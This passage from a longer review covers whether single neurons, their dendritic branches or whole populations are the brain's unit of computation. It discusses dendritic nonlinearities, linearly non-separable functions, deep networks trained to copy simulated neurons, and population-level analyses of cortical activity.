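In the first stage, each branch j adds up its own inputs x, weighted by synaptic strengths w, to give a total nⱼ. An S-shaped function s converts that total into the branch's output, which hardly responds to weak input, rises steeply over a middle range and then levels off. In the second stage, the cell body adds up the outputs of its m branches, each weighted by how strongly the branch affects the cell body (a), and the function g converts the sum into a firing rate y. This is also the formula for an artificial neural network with one hidden layer, with the cell's several dozen thin end branches as the hidden units. If s were a straight line, the two stages would merge into one weighted sum and the cell would be a point neuron.

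Suppose that s(n) = n⁴ / (n⁴ + 10⁴) and that all weights are 1. Eight active synapses on one branch produce an output of 0.29, but four on each of two branches produce only 0.05 in total. Forty active synapses produce more when they are spread out, giving 1.00 on one branch and 1.88 in total when split evenly between two. A point neuron would respond identically to both arrangements in each case.

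Recordings from brain slices broadly agree with the model. Stingl and colleagues report that inputs to different branches may simply add up at the cell body. The combined response to nearby inputs on the same branch follows an S-shaped curve. In rat cortex, two inputs to one branch could boost each other when they arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart. Drugs that block NMDA receptors removed the boost in seven of ten cells and reduced it in the other three.

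The formula leaves out some behaviour of real branches. A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, but some cortical dendrites respond more strongly when neighbouring synapses are activated in rapid sequence towards the cell body than away from it. The formula also treats branches as independent, although spikes that travel back from the cell body reach many of them at once. And it predicts firing rates, so it would not be enough for a circuit that depends on exact spike times.

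### A computation that no point neuron can perform

The usual argument that branches matter concerns what a neuron can compute at all. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, which signal yellow (A), a circle (B), a triangle (C) and green (D). It should fire for a yellow circle (A with B) or a green triangle (C with D), but not for a yellow triangle (A with C) or a green circle (B with D). This is a feature-binding problem because the neuron has to respond to the right combinations of features, not just to individual features.

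A point neuron with weights w and threshold θ would have to satisfy four conditions:

- w_A + w_B ≥ θ
- w_C + w_D ≥ θ
- w_A + w_C < θ
- w_B + w_D < θ

Adding the first two gives w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D ≥ 2θ. Adding the last two gives w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D < 2θ. These contradict each other, so no set of weights works, even if some are negative. *All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations* (Cazé, 2022) gives a proof of this kind. Functions like this one, which no weighted sum with a single threshold can compute, are called linearly non-separable.

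Two nonlinear branches are enough to solve the problem, in either of two ways. In the first, A and B contact one branch and C and D the other. A branch produces an NMDA spike, with an output of 1, only if both of its inputs are active, and the cell fires if the branch outputs add up to at least 1. In the second, A and C share one branch, and B and D share the other. Each branch's output saturates at 1, so one active input has the same effect as two, and the cell fires only if the branch outputs add up to 2.

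| Active inputs | Required response | Branches with NMDA spikes (A, B / C, D) | Saturating branches (A, C / B, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | fire | 1 + 0 = 1, fires | 1 + 1 = 2, fires |
| C and D | fire | 0 + 1 = 1, fires | 1 + 1 = 2, fires |
| A and C | stay silent | 0 + 0 = 0, silent | 1 + 0 = 1, silent |
| B and D | stay silent | 0 + 0 = 0, silent | 0 + 1 = 1, silent |

A brain made of point neurons could also bind the features in this example, but it would use three cells instead of one cell with nonlinear branches. One would respond to A and B together, another to C and D together, and a third would fire if either of the first two did.

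Both solutions also require each input to contact the right branch. Some neighbouring synapses respond to related features, and *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* describes a simulated neuron that learns to solve the problem by adjusting its synapses according to local calcium and reward. It is less clear how often real neurons acquire the necessary arrangement.

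### Saturation and the case for keeping the neuron as the unit

Researchers in this field focus mostly on NMDA spikes, but the table suggests that saturation can play much the same role. In *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) worked out how far this similarity extends. They gave a model neuron one nonlinear branch alongside an ordinary weighted sum, and searched its possible weights and thresholds to find which functions it could compute. All its inputs were excitatory, so an additional active input could never stop it from firing. They counted functions as the same if they differed only in how the inputs were labelled.

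Cazé and colleagues found that adding a dendritic branch to a neuron made no difference to the functions it could compute with up to three inputs. With four, either a spiking or a saturating branch added three functions that no point neuron can compute. A spiking branch added 89 functions with five inputs and more than 9,000 with six, and a saturating branch added somewhat fewer with six. They also proved that a neuron with enough branches of either type can compute every function possible with excitatory inputs alone.

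A spiking branch may be able to make the cell fire by itself, but a saturating branch can't do so in a linearly non-separable computation, where the cell fires only if several branches contribute. In the last column of the table, a branch's output is 1 both when the cell should fire and when it should not, so neither branch solves any part of the problem alone. This is a reason to regard the whole neuron as the unit even when its branches are nonlinear.

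Cazé's 2022 model strengthens this argument because it has no electrically separate branches. The cell has a single voltage, and its four inputs form two groups. Each group's conductance can't exceed 100 picosiemens, for instance because a small patch of membrane has a limited number of channels. Two active inputs produce a total conductance of 100 picosiemens if they are in the same group and 200 if they are in different groups. This difference lets the cell solve the feature-binding problem. The ability to compute linearly non-separable functions is thus poor evidence that a neuron contains several independent processors, since very small neurons with a single voltage might have it too. On this reading, nonlinear dendrites give the neuron a richer rule for turning inputs into spikes, but the computational unit is still the whole neuron.

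However, the two groups of synapses in this model act like the branches in other models, since each group combines its own inputs and has its own limit. Someone counting nonlinear subunits would still find two. The model also assumes these limits. Cazé suggests looking for the same behaviour in granule cells, the tiny and very numerous neurons of the cerebellum.

There is experimental evidence for the version with saturating branches. In *Demonstration that sublinear dendrites enable linearly non-separable computations*, Cazé, Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues (2024) studied stellate cells, small inhibitory neurons of the cerebellum with thin, passive dendrites. They bathed slices of cerebellum in an inactive form of glutamate and used brief laser pulses to activate it at chosen points. The cells were more likely to fire when the pulses were scattered than when they were clustered. The team then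 assigned yellow, green, circle and triangle to four points on a cell and tried the combinations. Because the experiment was expensive, they tested only four cells this way, and two gave the right pattern of responses in about half of the trials.

Simulations helped explain the failures. A model stellate cell solved the problem at a resting voltage of −68 millivolts. At −64 it also fired for one of the forbidden combinations, and at −72 it missed one of the required ones. Random fluctuations made errors more common even at the best voltage. The experiment shows that a real neuron can perform the computation, but the cell may not use it in a living brain, since it succeeds half the time within a range of a few millivolts.

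### Exclusive-or and human dendrites

Another linearly non-separable function is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the neuron fires if either of two inputs is active but not if both are. A cell with only excitatory inputs finds XOR harder to compute than feature binding. Neither an NMDA spike nor saturation will help, because in both cases more input to a branch never reduces its output. The cell needs inhibition, or a branch whose response falls when its input becomes too strong.

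In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) found such a response in human tissue. They recorded from the dendrites of pyramidal cells in the upper layers of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. Current injected into these dendrites triggered calcium spikes that were largest when the current was just strong enough to start one, and shrank as the current increased. Neither ordinary spikes nor NMDA spikes shrink with stronger current.

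Li, Sun and Zang (2026) note in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* that Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR with a compartmental model based on their measurements, not by recording a human neuron computing it. In the model, either of two groups of synapses caused a calcium spike on its own, but both together pushed the voltage so far past the threshold that the spike nearly disappeared.

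Li and colleagues tested the idea with more realistic input. In their equations, the calcium current is at full strength if the spike begins exactly at the dendrite's threshold, but drops to 43 per cent if the voltage is 10 millivolts above threshold and to 18 per cent at 20 millivolts above. When the synapses fired at random moments, the simulated cells responded to either group of synapses alone but not to both together, because the combined input held the dendrite at a high, steady voltage. This result held in three cell shapes, whether the synapses shared one branch or were spread over several. When the synapses fired simultaneously, the cells did not compute XOR. If real cells behave the same way, the same dendrite computes XOR with one pattern of timing and something else with another, so it has no fixed logical operation.

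It is also uncertain whether the finding is specific to humans and whether it is relevant to normal brain activity. In a report by the Berlin neuroscience network ECN, Matthew Larkum, who worked on the study, said that researchers know almost nothing about these dendrites in other species or about how they work when the whole brain is active.

### Dendrites in living animals

Experiments in brain slices and simulations show what branches can do when researchers choose their inputs. In a living animal, it is hard to tell whether a branch is acting independently, because any spike in the cell body can travel back into the dendrites. In 2019, Francioni and colleagues and Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues separately imaged calcium in the cell bodies and apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. Both groups found that the cell bodies and dendrites were mostly active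 together. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, describe similar results from several cortical areas, where purely local dendritic signals were relatively rare.

These results count against the idea that branches perform separate tasks much of the time, but they are weaker evidence against nonlinear branches in general. An NMDA spike in one branch may make the cell fire. The resulting spike at the cell body then spreads back through the dendrites and raises calcium nearly everywhere, so an experimenter would see the whole cell active together even though one branch had started it. Calcium imaging also misses small voltage changes that don't open calcium channels, including those caused by inhibition, as *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* explains.

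Noguchi, Terada and colleagues (2026) avoided this second problem in *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* by imaging voltage directly. They recorded from the dendrites and cell bodies of pyramidal neurons in CA3, another region of the hippocampus, while mice explored virtual environments for drops of water. Many of these neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

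The dendrites' activity depended on how familiar the environment was. According to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), dendrites generally matched the cell body in familiar environments. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell bodies quickly changed the locations at which they were active, but some dendrites kept the old pattern. In an entirely new environment, some dendrites took on the new pattern before the cell body did. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) adds that dendrites near the cell body changed faster than distant ones after the reward moved, while the distant dendrites changed first in the new environment. Dendrites that had been active together during exploration also stayed coordinated when the mice rested.

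Noguchi and colleagues conclude that the dendrites of a CA3 neuron contain multiple independent computational units, which can be active together with the cell body or separately from it, depending on the task. Attila Losonczy, who led the study, goes further in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, saying that dendrites "dramatically expand" the computational capacity of individual neurons and of the brain.

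Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Mesa that part of the effect might come from elsewhere. CA3 neurons are densely connected to each other. If other cells in the network switched to the new pattern first, their spikes would bring it to this neuron's dendrites before the cell body had received enough input to change. This could happen even if the dendrites were completely passive. Similarly, a branch could keep an old pattern because some of the cells that contact it had not changed yet. The recordings therefore show that voltage patterns in the dendrites and cell body can differ for a while, which is new and important, but they don't yet show that the dendrites perform a separate computation. To show that, an experimenter would have to know what inputs the branch received, or block its local spikes without changing the inputs.

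Mesa describes unpublished simulations of rat cortex by Eilif Muller's group that offer another possible explanation for the early change in distant dendrites. In the simulations, synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with the cell's own spikes to become stronger, while distant synapses could become stronger without any such spike if enough of them were active at once. Distant branches might then learn a new environment first, which would give them an active part in learning. However, the simulations concerned a different brain region, and Losonczy's group is still looking for the mechanism in CA3.

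A month after Noguchi and colleagues published their results, Raus Balind and colleagues reported a calcium imaging study of the same type of neuron. They followed 34 active cells in 15 mice and found that dendrites were generally active when the cell body was. Calcium signals in the dendrites were close in size to those in the cell body up to about 100 micrometres away, but matched less well further out. Some events were much larger in a dendrite than in the cell body, which suggests that they began in the dendrite. The researchers interpreted the fastest of these as local calcium spikes. The cell was often more active for a while afterwards, but this extra activity was not tied to any location.

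The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that dendrites near the cell body follow its activity closely, that distant dendrites are more independent, and that dendrites and the cell body are usually active together in familiar surroundings. The studies differ mainly on how much behaviourally useful information the independent activity contains, and their methods may explain part of that difference. Moore, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-cellular population imaging tools reveal stable apical dendrites in hippocampal area CA3*, also used calcium imaging and found that dendrites responded to location much as cell bodies did.

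### Branches and the three tests

The feature-binding problem shows that a description without branches can fail the test of sufficiency. Two input patterns with the same number of spikes, arriving at equally strong synapses, can have opposite effects on the cell because of where the synapses are. For such neurons, a list of synaptic events has to include locations. The two-layer formula suggests that a fairly coarse description may then be enough, at least to predict the firing rate of a simulated CA1 cell. Other researchers have studied the same question by training artificial networks to copy a neuron's behaviour. Theories of populations rarely mention dendrites because they are meant to predict the joint activity of many cells, not the response of each one.

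Evidence that the brain uses dendritic events is strongest for the large calcium plateaus that spread through much of a cell. Raus Balind and colleagues cite studies in which plateaus contributed to performance in sensory tasks, and others in CA1 in which plateaus gave neurons new place fields, the locations where a place cell fires. In their own CA3 recordings, they found only a few cases of plateaus producing new place fields. But because plateaus involve so much of the neuron, they do little to show whether a single branch is a unit. The evidence for local events is mostly correlational. For example, *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* reports that spikes in individual branches of CA1 place cells predicted well how precise and stable the place fields were. An experimenter would have to prevent these spikes to learn whether the place fields depend on them.

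Branches do badly on the counting test. Poirazi and colleagues treated each of several dozen end branches as one subunit. Cazé and colleagues estimated that a cerebellar stellate cell has perhaps ten subunits, and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* notes that there are several ways to define a dendritic compartment. The count can also depend on the signal. Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues suggest the space constant as a rough guide to a compartment's size. By that guide, a dendrite 100 micrometres long is a single compartment for steady voltages, which have a space constant of 300 micrometres, but about two compartments for brief synaptic signals, which have a space constant of 50 micrometres.

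A total per second would also require countable events on each branch. NMDA spikes are fairly distinct, though one that spreads into a neighbouring branch could count as one event or two. Saturation produces no distinct events, because a passive dendrite combines its inputs continuously for as long as they last.

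## The size of artificial network needed to imitate one neuron

Poirazi and colleagues predicted a simulated neuron's firing rate with a formula equivalent to a small two-layer network. Predicting each spike is harder, and some researchers measure a neuron's complexity by the size of the network needed to do this. If real neurons were point neurons, a single unit should be enough to imitate one. A network is deep if it has several layers of units between its input and its output.

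### Copying a simulated layer 5 neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) first checked that a network with one hidden unit could imitate a simulated point neuron with 100 synapses. The network's input was the spikes that had reached each synapse in the last 80 milliseconds. After training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity, it could predict almost perfectly when the neuron would fire.

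They then turned to a 639-segment compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from rat cortex. Synapses all over its dendrites received random spikes at rates that varied over time, and the cell fired about once a second on average. For each millisecond, the network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike, using only the recent input. The researchers tested each network on simulations not used in its training.

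They tried many designs, and most failed. The successful ones were temporal convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every moment, so that deeper layers can combine patterns over longer periods. The 2020 preprint describes a network of seven layers with 128 units each, or 896 units in all. The final paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Beniaguev had expected three or four, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*

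When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied it about as well as seven layers had copied the full version. A single unit was still not enough, so other features of the cell also mattered. In a separate test, a network with four hidden units was enough to copy one dendritic branch with nine synapses and working NMDA receptors. The need for depth seems to come from many such branches acting together.

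### What an accuracy of 99 per cent means

The simulated neuron fires in about one millisecond out of a thousand, so a network that always predicted silence would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore used the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The network gives every millisecond a score for how likely a spike is, and scores above a chosen threshold count as predicted spikes. Lowering the threshold catches more real spikes but also causes more false alarms. The curve plots the share of real spikes caught against the share of silent milliseconds wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold.

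The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than a randomly chosen silent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The seven-layer network had an AUC of 0.9911, so it ranked about 0.9 per cent of such pairs wrongly.

Even this leaves room for many errors, because most milliseconds are silent. To produce a train of spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold that wrongly predicted spikes in 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds. That is about two false alarms per second, for a cell that fires once per second. Some of these may be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as a false alarm.

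The number of layers also depends on how much error is acceptable. With the NMDA receptors in place, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9769. Someone who accepts that accuracy could say the neuron needs one layer instead of seven. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's depth and its complexity is not obvious. A single layer might match the deeper networks if it had exponentially more units. Beniaguev and colleagues present their result as an upper bound because their training might not have found the smallest network.

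### Human and rat neurons compared

A later study from the same group used a network of fixed size and measured how well it could copy different neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex in each species. *PNAS* published the study in July 2026 under a different title. For each neuron, the researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations, with random input adjusted so that the cell fired about once a second. They then trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict the neuron's output.

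They converted the AUC into a functional complexity index, which rises as the network's predictions get worse. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where the group released its trained networks, gives the formula:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is log₁₀ 100, or 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. For one human neuron, the AUC was 0.99277. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 7.23, whose logarithm is 0.86, and dividing by 2 gives an index of 0.43. For one rat neuron, the AUC was 0.99763. The same calculation gives 2.37, whose logarithm is 0.37, and an index of 0.19.

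The average index was 0.38 for the human neurons and 0.22 for the rat neurons. The groups did not overlap: the lowest human score was 0.31 and the highest rat score was 0.25. The ratio between the averages depends on which AUC the researchers chose as zero, so it does not show that human neurons are 70 per cent more complex. Had they chosen 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the same results would have given averages of about 0.59 and 0.48. The averages are more informative when converted back into errors. The network ranked a spike below a silent millisecond about 0.6 per cent of the time for a typical human neuron and 0.3 per cent for a typical rat neuron.

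Differences between cortical layers are less certain. Rat neurons in layer 5 scored about 0.04 higher on average than those in the upper layers. However, three training runs on one layer 5 neuron gave scores of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, even though the runs differed only in the network's random starting weights. The group used the lowest of the three scores for each neuron.

Much of the difference between species came from the size and shape of the dendrites. Their total surface area alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 per cent. The number of such branches accounted for only 29 per cent. Aizenbud and colleagues also report that 23 features together explain the index completely, but a formula with that many adjustable numbers can fit any 24 neurons perfectly.

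Synapses also accounted for part of the gap. When the researchers gave every neuron rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. The human synapses in the models had stronger currents, and their NMDA current rose more steeply with voltage. Either property alone raised the index only slightly, but both together raised it significantly. Not all the evidence supports these properties. Aizenbud and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Guilherme Testa-Silva and others, which found that human upper-layer neurons have a high threshold for NMDA spikes.

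A three-layer network reached an AUC above 0.99 for all 24 neurons. The earlier study needed at least five layers to reach that level, even though the new set included a rat layer 5 neuron from the same published source. Several differences between the simulations could explain this. In particular, the dendrites in the newer models had no voltage-sensitive channels apart from their NMDA receptors, so they could not produce calcium spikes. The comparison between species therefore leaves out the unusual calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human dendrites.

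### Does a neuron that is harder to copy compute more?

Nautilus' *We may owe our intelligence to our unique neurons* quotes Idan Segev, who worked on both studies, describing a single human neuron as "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device", and then multiplies this by 86 billion. The studies measured how hard a neuron is to imitate, so the claim requires a further inference from that difficulty to the computation a neuron performs.

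A three-layer network could be trained to predict in which milliseconds a stream will splash a particular stone, given the states of a thousand upstream taps that open and close at random. It would predict badly because turbulence magnifies tiny differences, even though the water obeys fixed physical laws. The stream would probably score higher than any of the 24 neurons, but this would be no reason to think that it computes more than they do. A cell that ignored its inputs and fired at random would score even higher. The network could only guess, so its AUC would be 0.5 and the cell's index would be log₁₀(500) / 2, or 1.35.

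The choice of network also affects the result. The point neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues simulated follows a short rule. Each input raises or lowers the voltage by 5 millivolts, the effect fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and the cell fires and resets at a threshold. The network that copied it had no memory, so it needed 8,000 weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each of 80 one-millisecond time steps. Its AUC was 0.9971, which the formula converts to an index of 0.23. This is about the same as the average for rat pyramidal neurons with the larger network, so comparing indices means little unless they come from the same network.

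Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers depend on the network used. Their argument relies on comparing neurons, all of which were tested with the same network and fired at the same average rate. When they retested some of the neurons with two-layer and seven-layer networks, the ranking stayed almost the same. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* shows a similar result for one neuron from each species. Deeper networks copied both neurons better, but the human one remained harder to copy.

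They can also answer the comparison with the stream. The simulated neurons have no random firing, and they are hard to copy because of features that let their branches combine inputs nonlinearly. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* also proposes an index that requires no artificial network: the largest number of NMDA spikes a neuron can produce at the same time without the spikes affecting each other. Simulated human upper-layer neurons again score higher, with about 25 independent spikes compared with 14 in rats. This makes it more plausible that the difference between species reflects the dendrites and not just a quirk of the network. However, the index still measures what the branches could do, not whether the brain uses them separately.

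*What can a neuron compute* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the complexity can be useful. It describes a way to train a simulated rat layer 5 neuron, in which an algorithm uses a deep network that copies the neuron to work out how to change the strength and position of each synapse. The trained neuron classified images and sounds much more accurately than a point neuron. It could also determine whether the number of active inputs, out of ten, was odd or even. Its performance fell markedly without its dendritic nonlinearities. But the algorithm adjusts all the synapses using detailed information about how each affects the output, and it is unknown whether a brain could find the same arrangements.

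All these results concern simulated neurons. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the original study compared one model with another. Researchers can't yet record all of a real neuron's inputs together with its output, and a real neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out. The upper bound that Beniaguev and colleagues found therefore applies only to their simulated cell.

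The result is also limited by the use of random input, which could bias it in either direction. If related inputs tend to arrive together on the same branch in a living brain, NMDA spikes may be more common than in the simulations, and the neuron may be harder to copy. If the brain uses only a small fraction of the possible input patterns, a much smaller network might be enough. In the 2021 paper, the trained network also worked well on inputs very different from its training inputs, which is good evidence that it had copied the simulated neuron's general behaviour. But this doesn't show how large a network would have to be to copy only the behaviour the brain uses.

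Recordings from real neurons seem at first to support a much simpler model. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) used a single artificial unit, a weighted sum followed by an S-shaped function, to predict whether a neuron was active from which other neurons were active in the same short period (30 milliseconds in the hippocampal recordings). Among 1,485 neurons in the mouse hippocampus, the activity of 214 others was enough to explain over 90 per cent of the variability in a typical neuron's activity. The share explained was 91 per cent in the mouse visual cortex and 62 per cent in *C. elegans*. Lynn concludes that simple artificial models can describe most neurons despite their intricate biology.

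However, Lynn selected the inputs by how well they predicted each neuron, without knowing which of them had synapses on it. Suppose that two neurons both compute exclusive-or on the same pair of inputs. Neither is a point neuron, but each predicts the other perfectly, so a model with a single weight would explain all of their activity. Simple models may therefore succeed because neurons in the same population have much in common, even if each neuron is hard to copy from its synaptic inputs. This also means that predicting the activity of a whole population over tens of milliseconds may not require a deep network for every cell.

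## Populations of neurons

If neurons in the same population have as much in common as Lynn's results suggest, the unit of computation may be larger than a single cell. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (Saxena and Cunningham, 2019) describes a trend towards treating populations of neurons as the essential unit. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) defines the population doctrine as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation.

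The idea behind the population doctrine predates its name. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb argued that activity can reverberate within an assembly of connected cells in ways that nobody could understand by studying each cell alone. The ability to record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once is new. The doctrine also goes beyond averaging over neurons to estimate a firing rate, because it concerns the pattern that the neurons in a population form together, even when they all behave differently.

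### Three neurons as a point in space

Suppose three neurons are firing at 10, 20 and 15 spikes per second. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, (10, 20, 15), in a space with one axis for each neuron, called the state space. The point is the population's state. As the firing rates change, the point moves and traces a path, or trajectory. The same mathematics applies to a hundred neurons, with a hundred axes.

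Now suppose that the third neuron's rate is always the average of the other two. The states (10, 20, 15), (20, 20, 20) and (30, 10, 20) then all lie on one flat plane. Two numbers are enough to specify any of them, so the activity of the three neurons has only two dimensions. The states that occur in a population form its manifold, which here is part of the plane. A state such as (10, 20, 40) lies off the manifold. Ebitz and Hayden point out that such states may be rare rather than impossible, since experimenters who record only a few neurons for a short time could miss them.

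Manifolds can also be curved. If the three neurons' activity only moved around a circle in the plane, a single number would give its position, so the circle has one intrinsic dimension. It has two embedding dimensions because it takes up two dimensions of the space. In flies and mice, the activity of neurons that track the direction of the animal's head seems to move around a circle like this, because an animal that keeps turning eventually faces its starting direction again.

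A subspace is a smaller set of directions within the state space. For example, a muscle might respond only to the sum of the first two neurons' rates. A move from (10, 20, 15) to (20, 20, 20) raises that sum from 30 to 40, but a move from the same point to (20, 10, 15) leaves it at 30. The second move lies in the muscle's null space, the directions that have no effect on it. Motor cortex may use such directions to prepare a movement without starting it.

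Researchers often use principal component analysis to find the important directions in a recording. It picks the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) distinguishes subspaces that an analyst defines in this way from true manifolds, whose shape is reproducible.

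### Rotating activity in motor cortex

One of the best-known population results concerns reaching, during which neurons in motor cortex respond in complicated ways. Researchers had long disagreed about which features of the movement these neurons represent. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) looked instead for order in the activity across the population. They analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from four monkeys and 364 recordings from electrode arrays in two of them. The monkeys made between 27 and 108 types of reach, and had time to prepare each one while they waited for a signal to move.

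The researchers averaged each neuron's firing rate over repetitions of each reach, reduced the population to its first six principal components, and searched these for a plane in which the state rotated. In such a plane, with coordinates a and b, a pure rotation follows the equations

da/dt = −ωb

db/dt = ωa

where ω sets the speed. The current state therefore determines where the activity goes next.

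They found that the state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the monkey's hand moved in opposite directions. The rotation lasted only 1 to 1.5 cycles. A single plane contained 28 per cent of the variance in the data on average, and two or three planes together contained 50 to 70 per cent. The state just before the movement made the later states fairly predictable. Individual neurons were not predictable in this way, since their preferences before and during a reach were almost uncorrelated. Simulated neurons that represented the hand's velocity did not produce consistent rotations.

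Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, offered a more ordinary explanation. They reanalysed 218 of the neurons and found that these reached their peak firing in roughly the same order whatever the reach. Any consistent sequence can look like a rotation. For example, if two neurons' rates follow the same wave a quarter of a cycle apart, plotting one against the other gives a circle. The team then simulated 218 neurons unconnected to movement, each responding one millisecond after the last and with a random strength. Analysing this activity with the original method also produced circles once the sequence began at different times in different conditions, but produced none when all the neurons responded together.

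This weakens the claim that the rotations show how motor cortex generates movement, because input from another brain area could produce the same sequence. The sequence is still a property of the population that a recording of one neuron would not reveal.

### Sequences that monkeys could not reverse

Researchers have used brain-computer interfaces, which convert recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor, to test whether such patterns constrain the brain. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) describes an experiment by Patrick Sadtler and others that recorded about 90 units in monkeys' motor cortex. The joint activity of these units occupied about ten dimensions. The researchers then changed the rule that converted activity into movement. The monkeys learned the new rule faster and controlled the cursor more accurately when the rule used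 patterns within those ten dimensions than when it required patterns outside them. A later analysis found that the monkeys had reused the old patterns for different movements instead of learning new ones.

In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), a team including Aaron Batista and Byron Yu applied the same approach to the order of the patterns. They challenged monkeys to change the natural time course of activity in their motor cortex, including by producing it in reverse. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the monkeys could not do this even when they could see what was required and would have been rewarded. The researchers attribute the fixed sequences to the wiring of the circuit. In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) emphasises that these dynamics cannot change rapidly, which leaves open the possibility of slower change.

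These experiments are stronger evidence than the rotations because the monkeys had a reason to abandon their usual patterns and still kept to them. But connections between individual neurons could create the same constraint, so the result doesn't show that the population is a more basic unit than the neurons in it.

### How many dimensions the activity has

Humphries distinguishes two ways to interpret the finding that a population's activity has few dimensions. The weak principle is that reducing the dimensions is a useful way to summarise a complicated recording. The strong principle is that the brain computes with a signal of few dimensions, and uses many neurons to carry it because single cells and synapses are unreliable. The population counts as a unit of computation only under the strong principle.

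Recordings from visual cortex are hard to reconcile with a very small number of dimensions. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The responses did not fit into any clearly smaller set of dimensions, but the variance along the nth principal component fell in proportion to 1/n. If this held exactly for 2,800 components, the first ten would contain 34 per cent of the variance and the first hundred 61 per cent, but it would take about 1,200 to reach 90 per cent.

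*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes this result. Using a new method for separating signal from noise, the study found that the variance falls off faster in the later components, so the activity has substantially fewer dimensions. It also found that models of visual cortex predicted the main components over 25 per cent better than they predicted single neurons. This is a good reason to describe the activity at the level of the population, whether or not the brain itself uses it at that level.

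The number of dimensions also depends on how researchers process the data. Humphries discusses another recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, in which 128 components accounted for 86 per cent of the variance. The original researchers regarded 128 as high, but it is only about 1 per cent of the possible number. Humphries argues that it could be too low, because the microscope took one image every 500 milliseconds, and shorter time steps would make the neurons look less correlated and increase the number of dimensions. He argues that it could also be too high, because the method counted embedding dimensions, and the number of intrinsic dimensions could be lower.

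### Barlow's neuron doctrine and concept cells

An older tradition treats single neurons as meaningful in themselves. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He suggested that the brain represents a scene with as few active neurons as possible, that each of these neurons responds to something about as specific as the meaning of a word, and that faster firing indicates greater certainty that this thing is present.

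Recordings from people with epilepsy later seemed to support Barlow. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, where surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of seizures. One neuron responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to most other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

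The brain probably has more than one neuron for each concept. Electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the cells in a region, so they would almost never find the only neuron for Jennifer Aniston. Ebitz and Hayden make the same point about all tuned neurons, and infer that the brain's code is highly redundant. The Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow in a later session. The evidence therefore fits a small population of highly selective neurons representing each concept, which is close to what Barlow proposed.

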